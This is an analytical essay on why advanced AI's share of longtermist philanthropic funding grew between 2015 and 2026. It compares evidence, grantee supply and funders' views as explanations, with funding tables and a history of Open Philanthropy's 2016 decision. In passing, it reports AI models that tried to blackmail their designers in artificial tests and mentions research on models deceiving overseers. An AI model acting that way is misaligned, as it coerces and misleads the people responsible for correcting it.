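# Why AI's share of longtermist funding grew: evidence, grantee supply or funders' views

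## The funders and the three explanations

Longtermist funding is philanthropy that donors choose mainly for its effect on the long-term future. Most of it pays for work to reduce global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large part of humanity or leave civilisation unable to recover. The main risks it addresses are advanced AI that people misuse or cannot control, pandemics caused by engineered pathogens, and nuclear war. Smaller sums go to work such as forecasting, or finding ways to feed people after a disaster that ruins harvests.

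The share of longtermist funding that goes to making advanced AI safe and well governed ("AI's share") grew between 2015 and 2026. People disagree about why. Some credit better evidence that AI is dangerous and near, others the growing number of organisations able to use the money, and others the convictions of a few grantmakers and donors. Much of the argument concerns transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and timelines (estimates of when it will arrive).

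### Who gives the money

The largest longtermist grantmaker is Coefficient Giving. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017). It became an independent organisation, Open Philanthropy, in June 2017 and took its present name in November 2025. By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of that went to global health and farm animal welfare, so its total budget is a poor measure of longtermist funding.

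Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a platform that makes grants itself, estimates that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than its estimates for the twelve other funders in its table combined. Explaining why AI's share grew therefore largely means explaining decisions made by one organisation and the household behind it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, with programmes on AI and nuclear weapons. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, concentrates on AI. Macroscopic, a Swiss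 nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, also fund AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large newcomer. According to the July 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the other large funders had been in the field for a long time, and AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

### How a grant gets made

Suppose a few researchers want two years of salaries and computing time to test whether AI models deceive their overseers. Coefficient Giving's leaders decided to have an AI programme before these researchers spoke to anyone there. They choose causes by asking whether a problem is important, neglected by others and tractable, as Open Philanthropy explained in its review of 2024. Evidence about AI affects this choice, mostly through their judgement of importance. The supply of grantees also affects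 it, because a problem is hardly tractable if nobody is available to work on it.

A grantmaker then has to notice the researchers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), an AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a mix of outside proposals, renewals of earlier grants, and new grantees that the staff create by spotting a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it.

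An investigator then usually talks to the researchers and writes a short note, and senior staff decide whether the idea deserves more time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. A full investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. The investigator asks what the work would achieve, what could go wrong, and what the group would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then makes the case in a longer write-up, and managers usually decide within a week or two. Coefficient Giving had shortened this process by September 2026, when a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

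The organisation has been open about how much its grants depend on one person's judgment. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that it preferred to rely on a programme officer who knows a field well, and that a grant needed neither a strong track record nor a demonstrable evidence base. According to a March 2017 update, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least 50% of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% could go ahead without meeting either condition, subject to basic checks. Up to half of an officer's money could therefore go to grants that had not persuaded senior staff.

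Once staff have approved a grant, they recommend it to a funding partner such as Good Ventures, which does legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this point are funded, and most of the rest are stopped at the grantee's own request. Donors still have influence before this point, since staff have little reason to spend three months on a proposal that the donor will refuse. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures opts not to pursue some opportunities that staff consider outstanding, such as funding certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair, and Moskovitz as a member, of both boards that govern Coefficient Giving's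 staff.

At SFF, by contrast, Tallinn publishes guidance on his philanthropic priorities, and a panel of part-time evaluators, called recommenders, reads the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines the curves into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust. The recommenders often disagree widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that one group of recommenders assigned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, $46,000 and another group assigned it $1,561,000. The groups had somewhat different remits, so not all of that gap is disagreement about the same question, but it gives an idea of how much a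 proposed grant can depend on who evaluates the application.

### Marginal return and the limits on spending

SFF's curves describe marginal return, which is the good that the next dollar does in an area. This usually falls as spending there rises. Coefficient Giving has used the same idea to divide its budget. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has tried to equalise marginal returns within cause areas and sometimes across them. If a dollar does more good in one area than in another, money should move there until the difference disappears.

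A toy model shows what this implies for AI's share. Suppose a funder thinks x dollars spent on AI do a × ln(x) of good, and y dollars spent on all other risks do b × ln(y). To maximize the good it expects to do, the funder equalizes the marginal returns, a/x and b/y, which makes AI's share of the budget a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, AI gets half. If a then doubles, AI gets two thirds.

The trouble is that a can double for very different reasons. New findings might show that the danger is twice as great. Better organisations might appear that achieve twice as much with the same money. Or a new programme head might arrive who had always thought the number was twice as high. The budget looks the same in each case, so AI's share cannot by itself settle the dispute. (Real budgets are also messier than the model. Open Philanthropy divided its capital among buckets that follow different moral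 and methodological beliefs, a practice it calls worldview diversification, and so did not simply send each dollar to the highest return.)

Two limits can also hold spending below the level a funder would like. Absorptive capacity is how much money a field's organisations can spend well in a given period. Grantmaker capacity is how many grants a funder's staff can find, assess and approve in that time. They are easy to confuse because both can leave money unspent. Muehlhauser's complaint is about grantmaker capacity. He says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year, even if there are projects worth funding.

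### The three explanations at their strongest

The argument from evidence is that funders gave more to AI because the evidence changed. When Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015, the worry rested mostly on theory. Ten years later Coefficient Giving could point to models that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, and to others that outperformed human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens. Capabilities kept rising, and many experts shortened their timelines. A funder that wants to do the most good ought to respond to such evidence, whoever works there. Berger's account is good support for this view because he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, but by March 2026 he was writing that people with short timelines had predicted events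 much more accurately than he had. The argument also doesn't require strong evidence at the start. Berger told Smith that the original interest in AI rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and even a modest rise in a small probability can matter a great deal when the possible loss is enormous.

The supply explanation can hold even if a funder's beliefs never changed. A funder may think for years that AI is the greatest risk and still find little to spend money on. Berger recalls that a lack of both talent and strategic clarity held back Open Philanthropy's early AI grantmaking. Training programmes then produced researchers, new groups gave them places to work, and more capable models gave them something to experiment on. By October 2025 Coefficient Giving saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. On this account, AI's share rose because the funder had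 more ways to act on a belief it already held. This explanation requires the supply of AI grantees to have grown faster than the supply in other areas. If biosecurity and nuclear organisations had multiplied just as fast, the total budget would have grown but AI's share would not.

Other foundations could read the same papers and meet the same applicants, yet Berger says very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI risk in the early years. Funders' views are one possible explanation. Nobody can observe how far a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a grantmaker's prior beliefs matter more here than they would in, say, malaria prevention. A handful of people with strong beliefs about AI had the trust of a few very rich donors. A different handful might just as sincerely have built their programme around pandemics or nuclear war.

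### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when one thing changes and the others stay put.

| Event | If evidence drove the share | If grantee supply drove it | If funders' views drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates of AI risk rise, or timelines shorten | The share rises soon afterwards | The share waits until organisations can use more money | The share rises only where the people in charge accept the new estimates |
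| Those estimates soften | The share falls | The share holds while organisations can still use the money | The share holds while the same people decide |
| New organisations appear or old ones expand | Little happens unless estimates move too | Money that was waiting goes out, and the share rises | Little happens unless the people in charge favour the newcomers |
| A programme head or donor changes | The share stays roughly the same | The share stays roughly the same | The share moves towards the newcomer's views |
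| Funders with different staff face the same evidence | They move alike | They move alike, because they draw on the same organisations | They differ |

Some of these tests separate the explanations better than others. If funders with different staff change their AI funding together, their views become a less likely explanation, but the cause could still be evidence, grantee supply or herding, in which funders follow others' choices instead of their own information. A softening of estimates is a better test, because an organisation that has hired thirty people still needs their salaries after forecasters push their dates back. If AI's share fell anyway, evidence would be the natural explanation. A change of staff is informative only when its cause is unrelated to views on AI, for instance when somebody leaves for family reasons. If the leadership replaces a programme head because it has changed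 its mind about AI, the appointment results from that change rather than causing it.

### Why they are hard to separate

Funders create some of their own grantees. Coefficient Giving recruits founders for organisations that it thinks should exist, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund more of them. Berger writes that many of its best grants went to groups that it had in effect incubated. A grant to such a group fits the supply explanation, since the funder waited until there was an organisation to fund, but the organisation exists because somebody at the funder already believed in the work.

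It can be just as hard to tell why an organisation is unfunded. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, named five AI safety groups that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked how there could be a shortage of grantmakers when there were such obvious places to send money. Muehlhauser answered that a group might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or might have good uses for more money but not good enough to meet the funder's bar. Others might have become able to use more money since their last grant, or be waiting in a queue that no one had time to work through. These explanations are reasonable, but usually only the funder knows whether a funding gap reflects the grantee's choice, a judgment about returns or a lack of staff.

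People can also interpret the same evidence differently. For years Berger and his colleagues on the AI side worked in the same organisation and had access to the same research, but they disagreed about how much AI work mattered. Evidence also affects who a funder hires. As timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, and people who join such a team will probably take short timelines seriously already. A later rise in spending could then be attributed to the new staff's views, even though they were hired because of the evidence.

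Progress in AI affects the evidence, the supply of grantees and funders' views all at once. It supplies evidence of danger and, as Coefficient Giving observed in 2025, increases the number of qualified researchers who want to work on safety. It also creates donors. Smith reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could generate $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, much of it held by people who have spent their careers on AI and presumably have firm views about it.

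Why a funder made a decision is also a separate question from whether the decision later looked right. A grantmaker can be right on a hunch or wrong after weighing the evidence carefully. Berger says the early AI bets have "aged really well", and events since 2015 make that easy to believe, but this doesn't show why funders made them. What people wrote at the time is therefore a better guide to their reasons than what they recall ten years later, although grant write-ups are also biased, because the investigator wrote them to persuade a manager to approve the grant.

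## How large AI's share was and how it is counted

AI's share of longtermist funding seems to have risen most between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 AI received about half of the money for AI and biosecurity (work to prevent pandemics or limit their damage). By 2024 its share at the largest funder was about 85%. Funding has grown roughly sixfold since 2024, but AI's share has hardly changed.

Nobody publishes a consistent series from 2015 to 2026, so the table below combines figures from different funders and years. It compares AI only with biosecurity because the figures for other risks are less complete. The FTX Future Fund, in the second row, was a short-lived longtermist fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

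| Funder and period | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist funders together, 2019 | $40M | $41M | 49% |
| FTX Future Fund, February to June 2022 | $20M | $30M | 40% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | $168M | $30M | 85% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351M | $65M | 84% |
| SFF, 2025 | $29M | $2.6M | 92% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion (expected for the whole year) | over $150M (to early September) | 87% |

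### From 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) covers 107 AI grants from 2015 to 2021 and fits a straight line to the annual totals. The line rises by about $9 million a year, from roughly $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021 (in 2020 dollars). The annual totals were often far from the line, partly because Open Philanthropy makes large multi-year grants. In 2021, for instance, it awarded CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, $11 million over five years, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. A tally by award date counts all of that money in 2021.

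Extending the early trend to 2025 gives $105 million. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year, so its AI funding clearly rose above the trend, even if the two figures don't cover exactly the same work.

These are amounts, not shares. The earliest usable share comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours gives career advice within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement's donors gave $416 million in 2019. About $260 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a figure averaged over 2017 to 2019 to smooth out large grants.

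The rest of the estimate is less solid. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year to longtermist and movement-building work, then divided that sum among causes based on its impressions. It did not check the results with the funders. If $10 million counted under biosecurity had actually gone to AI, AI's share of the two causes' combined funding would rise from 49% to 62%, still well below 85%.

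The FTX Future Fund gave more money to biosecurity than to AI, though in fewer grants. By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of these but only 15% of the money. Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes received 30, worth $30 million in total, and three of them accounted for $18 million of that. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data* (2022) list what else the fund paid for, including $34 million for effective altruism itself and smaller sums for economic growth and relations between great powers.

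A few months of grants are a small sample, and the fund shut down in November 2022 after FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund's AI grants had reached about $32 million by August, though it may never have paid some of them. Still, a large longtermist fund could give less to AI than to biosecurity as late as mid-2022.

By contrast, AI's share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants rose. The same overview estimates that AI had received about half of the roughly $20 million the fund had granted since 2017, but about two thirds of the $6.7 million it granted in 2023. EA Funds, which ran the fund, puts its final total at just under $35 million in more than 820 grants. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, so AI's share of its grants will be close to 100% whatever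 applications it receives.

### From 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving published its figures for these three years in September 2026. The AI figures cover technical safety research, security (for example, stopping thieves from copying an AI model) and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start).

The 87% for 2026 is probably too high, because it compares a full year of expected AI money with about eight months of biosecurity money. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $225 million by the end of December, and AI's share of the two would be about 82%. That projection is uncertain because grants don't arrive evenly. For example, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million of its AI money in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Still, both 82% and 87% are close to the 85% for 2024.

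Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets both slightly more than doubled in 2025, so whatever led it to spend more affected the two areas about equally. The billion dollars expected for 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI has been crowding out biosecurity in the last two years. The parallel growth also means that an explanation of AI's rising share at this funder must apply mainly to the years before 2024. Findings that appeared only in 2025 or 2026 may explain why spending grew, but not most of the change in AI's share.

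AI's share was even larger in SFF's 2025 round, which recommended about $34.2 million for 89 organisations. An outside analysis assigned each organisation one or two cause areas based on its website and its work over the previous two years. The minimum for AI, $28.2 million (82% of the round), counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI. The maximum, $30.6 million (89%), adds the full amounts for organisations that combine AI with another cause. The average of the two is $29.4 million (86%). By the same method, biosecurity received about 7% and other catastrophic risks about 0.5%.

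Taking the average assumes that half of the money for mixed organisations was meant for AI. This is arbitrary, but it makes little difference because mixed organisations received only about $2.5 million. The bounds don't allow for organisations being sorted into the wrong category. The analysis sorted organisations by their recent work, and many of SFF's earlier grantees have moved into AI in the last year or two. AI's share of a funder's grants can therefore rise even if it keeps supporting the same organisations. No equally careful breakdown exists for SFF's earlier rounds, so the 86% can't show how fast AI's share rose.

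### What belongs in the total

The choice of total can change AI's share more than any of these uncertainties can. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, roughly half of it to catastrophic risks. Moore works at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The right-hand column below combines these totals with Coefficient Giving's own AI figure.

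| Total used | AI's share in 2019, all funders | AI's share in 2025, Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| All giving | 10% | about 35% |
| Giving to catastrophic risks | 43% | about 70% |
| AI and biosecurity only | 49% | 84% |

AI's share rose on every count. Its share of all giving more than tripled, while its share of the narrower totals less than doubled. Some of the increase in the top row arises because the 2019 total covers all funders and the later one covers a single funder. The 2019 total includes about $100 million that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave to global health through GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's AI funding was about 18% of the $2 billion that Moore counts for all funders in 2025.

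The 70% in the middle row is also uncertain because Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity figures add up to $416 million, about $84 million less than Moore's rounded $500 million. Some of the difference may be work on AI policy, which Coefficient Giving does not mention when describing its AI figure. The rest could be forecasting or general work on catastrophic risks. If all $84 million went to AI, the share would be 87%.

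AI's share of all giving can also change without any change in AI funding. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and EA Funds reports that it later raised this to $1 billion. If AI receives $1 billion and biosecurity $150 million in 2026, the larger GiveWell commitment would reduce AI's share of the money for these three purposes from about 75% to about 47%. AI's share of all giving would be lower still, since farm animal welfare and other programmes also receive money. The share can fall this far without any change in AI risk, the supply of AI organisations or anyone's opinion of them.

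Smaller differences in which grants the total includes have less effect on AI's share. 80,000 Hours counted all grants in Open Philanthropy's database, whereas *Historical EA funding data* leaves out grants in areas such as criminal justice reform, which made up about 20% of Open Philanthropy's giving. Removing all near-term US policy grants from the 2019 total would raise AI's share only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

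Giving to catastrophic risks is the closest match to longtermist funding, although it is harder to measure than giving to AI and biosecurity alone. Moore estimates that its share of all effective giving rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Coefficient Giving was responsible for the rise. Among all other funders, the share fell from about 20% to 10%, or from 30% to 20% without GiveWell. Funders other than Coefficient Giving and GiveWell gave about $100 million to catastrophic risks in both years, while their giving to other causes grew. Moore's data exclude a few funders that didn't share their figures, such as Macroscopic, so this comparison could miss growth among them.

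The estimate for 2024 also looks low. A fifth of $1.2 billion is $240 million, and Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI and biosecurity alone came to $198 million. Adding Moore's estimate for all other funders gives a share of about a quarter. Part of the gap may arise because funders can commit money in one year and pay it the next. The increase in 2025 was probably real, but it may have been closer to five percentage points than ten.

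### Where fieldbuilding belongs

Fieldbuilding is hard to assign to a cause because a course or a careers service can send people into several fields. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it filed under AI, and $4.8 million to 80,000 Hours, which it filed under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. Counting only grants labelled AI would leave out the larger grant, even though some of the people 80,000 Hours advises go on to work on AI.

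The labels on grants are not always consistent. Open Philanthropy filed its 2019 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism under "Other Areas", but the 2018 grant to the same organisation appears under "Effective Giving and Careers" in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

Counting grants by Open Philanthropy's categories produces errors in both directions. Among grants from around early 2025, Open Philanthropy filed $2.3 million for Global Shield and $580,000 for Good Ancestors Policy under AI, though the grant titles describe advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. A count of only AI grants would miss $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, filed under Global Catastrophic Risks, and a small grant to AI Safety Hungary, filed under capacity building. Work on whether AI could help people make biological weapons could reasonably go under AI or biosecurity,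 and Open Philanthropy put SecureBio's dashboard of AI's biological capabilities under AI.

Whether fieldbuilding counts as AI funding especially affects the figures for the early years. Coefficient Giving recalls that its first AI grants went mainly to talent pipelines and early-stage research centres. Leaving fieldbuilding out of the early figures but including it in later ones would exaggerate the growth of AI's share.

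The 2019 estimate by 80,000 Hours has a separate $26 million category for effective altruism, rationality and research into which causes matter most. Counting all of it as AI fieldbuilding is surely too generous, but it puts a rough limit on the problem. AI's share of combined AI and biosecurity funding in 2019 would be 62% instead of 49%, and the rise to 85% by 2024 would be 23 percentage points instead of 36.

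One can also leave fieldbuilding out of both years. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024. With $30 million for biosecurity, AI's share is 63%, up from 49% in 2019. The 2024 figure is too low because it also leaves out security and policy work. AI's share rose whether or not fieldbuilding is counted, but the size of the rise depends heavily on that choice.

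The same ambiguity makes three figures look like competing estimates of Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2024: $46 million, about $50 million and $168 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the public grants database to estimate $46 million for 2023. This is easy to mistake for a 2024 figure because the overview was last updated in January 2025. Berger's figure of about $50 million covers 2024, but only technical research. Open Philanthropy had a separate programme for capacity building and a separate team for AI governance and policy.

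The $168 million also covers 2024 and includes security and fieldbuilding. If "technical research" means the same thing in both of the 2024 figures, about $118 million went to these other purposes. Much of the difference between $46 million for 2023 and $168 million for 2024 comes from what each figure includes, so the two figures are not evidence that AI spending more than tripled in a year.

### Missing and late grants

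Open Philanthropy gave some grants two labels, a broad one such as "Longtermism" and a narrower one for AI. Its website showed both, but its downloadable file kept only one. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found 107 AI grants on the website and only three with the AI label in the file. In a similar calculation using the file's labels, AI funding grew by about $3 million a year between 2015 and 2021, a third of the rate calculated from the website's labels. Much of the difference was presumably counted under "Longtermism", which grew by almost $9 million a year.

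This misled a commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, who calculated from the file that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI so far in 2022, about a tenth of what the FTX Future Fund had given. The compiler replied that the file listed a March AI grant of over $13 million under "Longtermism". Counting that grant as AI raises AI's share of the $42.5 million in recorded longtermist grants from 4% to at least 35%.

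Other grants appear in the public database late or not at all. Berger says it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. One tally of the database came to $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, while Berger's figure was $50 million. In late 2025, the database may have been missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

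Gaps of this size could make a share almost meaningless. Suppose a database lists $80 million for AI and $20 million for other risks, but omits half of all the money granted. AI's recorded share is 80%, but its true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing money went to AI, to 90%, if all of it did. The recorded share is accurate only if the missing grants are split between causes in the same way as the published ones, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Coefficient Giving's own totals are therefore a better guide to recent years than counts of its public grants, even though outsiders can't check those totals grant by grant.

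A November 2025 update of the 2022 compilation had this problem. It first seemed to show a steady fall in effective altruist funding since 2022, but its compiler withdrew that conclusion after adding other funders and an allowance for Open Philanthropy's unpublished and late grants. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants in the same update showed funding for AI growing while funding for other catastrophic risks stayed roughly level compared with the previous five years. If that is right, AI's share initially rose because new money went to AI, without a matching cut elsewhere. But the breakdown relied on an incomplete public record, and particular organisations may have lost funding even if the totals stayed level.

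Public counts can also be too high. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at about $400 million, while the funder's own figure is $351 million. The bulletin adds up public grants from two funds, one of which, the GCR Opportunities Fund, covers more than AI. Policy grants may also account for some of the difference.

Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so the same dollars can be counted once when Open Philanthropy grants them to the fund and again when the fund regrants them. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* avoids this by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from its totals.

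The overview also leaves out a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million received in 2021 by the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI and other catastrophic risks. The gift was larger than Coefficient Giving's AI figures for 2024 and 2025 combined. Counting all of it as AI funding in 2021 would make AI's share appear to peak that year and then collapse, though the drop would not reflect any grantmaker's decision.

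## Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI, 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems recognised images and played Go. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director and a co-founder of GiveWell, led the change. In 2012 he had published a long list of reasons to doubt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose ideas had introduced him to the subject.

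### Why experts seemed unconcerned

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism movement. Their main concern was value alignment, the problem of giving a very capable AI system goals that match human values. He accepted that such systems were possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed they would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he assumed experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them.

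MIRI's staff pictured future AI as an agent that acts on the world to achieve its goals. By 2012, Karnofsky thought the main counterargument was that people might instead build AI as a tool, which would work out an answer and leave humans to decide what to do with it. His friends in technical fields often found this idea intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke with could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely.

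He began to doubt his explanation after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. Few seemed to have specific reasons for dismissing it.

The biggest change came with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, even though such a widely discussed book gave experts a good occasion to offer a strong rebuttal if they had one. He saw no machine learning researcher use the tool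 argument, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, which two people attended on Open Philanthropy's behalf. An open letter followed, and in March Open Philanthropy wrote that the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful preparatory research was possible. In 2016 Karnofsky was more cautious about the letter, which he thought was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he took the reports from the conference as confirmation that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

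He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks involve a mix of technical and social questions that don't bear directly on any recognised near-term problem, so no branch of computer science had a natural reason to study them. This explained why experts were silent without assuming that they had a rebuttal. He became less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, and he gave more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. This removed a check on his judgment, because he had less reason to reconsider when outside experts were indifferent.

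Most of this was evidence about the state of the debate. The lack of a good rebuttal doesn't show that AI is dangerous, let alone that the danger is near. But Karnofsky also learned about the technology. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems that were hard to inspect. He had previously thought both problems unlikely.

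After the conference, Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on AI risk, which could have made AI a worse choice for a new funder. Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had persuaded him had also persuaded other donors. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. By May 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

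### The 2016 forecast

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He called this figure moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

The public evidence included rapid progress in deep learning. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. In the most useful survey he found, Müller and Bostrom had asked AI researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He put limited weight on the survey because the respondents had probably answered off the cuff, and because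 people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

He relied more on detailed discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines, and considered how each might be solved. Three other early-career researchers later joined them. It was not clear that the list was very long or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error, and some might have overlapping solutions. Taken together, the estimates of the people working on the list suggested a chance of 10% or more.

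Karnofsky described the three advisers as close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers, but they gave him long, specific discussions of a kind that no survey offered. He thought it unrealistic to expect his post to convince outsiders. He also didn't publish the list, so readers could check the most important part of his argument only by finding their own advisers.

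Karnofsky did look for outside criticism. By May 2016 he and his colleagues had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they didn't know well, and had held 25. He reports in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that they met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question. The conversations were reasonable evidence that the plan would not antagonise the field, but weaker evidence that the forecast was right. Karnofsky still listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

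Without the forecast, Karnofsky wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. He said his estimate would have been lower if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, if his advisers had given lower estimates, or if the surveys had pointed to much later dates. His ranking of AI therefore depended on evidence, though much of that evidence was his friends' judgments. Open Philanthropy later described the view that transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within a few decades as "very contentious".

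### Staff time came before money

Few organisations were ready to use large grants, and Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly. This normally counted against a cause, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff time than of money. He made an exception for AI because he thought the case for it was strong enough, and because work in 2016 could help Open Philanthropy find better grants later. He described the decision as a bet of senior staff time more than of money. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to effective altruism, would each spend a lot of time on it.

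In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky puts 2016 AI grants at about $11 million and biosecurity grants at a little over $21 million. AI therefore received only about a third of the money for the two causes in the year that Open Philanthropy made its largest bet on AI.

Biosecurity already had an established organisation that could use a large grant, the Center for Health Security, which received $16 million. In AI, Open Philanthropy used about half of the money ($5.56 million) to start CHAI, the safety centre at Berkeley, and so was creating part of the field it wanted to fund. Another $2.4 million went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked.

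Open Philanthropy committed staff to AI before many groups could use its money, and partly because so few could. This counts against grantee supply as the reason for the decision, because if supply had been the reason, Open Philanthropy would have waited until there were more such groups. Supply better explains why AI received so little money at first.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The next year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). Karnofsky said that MIRI had addressed some of his criticisms of how it was run, so his coming to accept its arguments doesn't fully explain the grants.

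### The OpenAI grant

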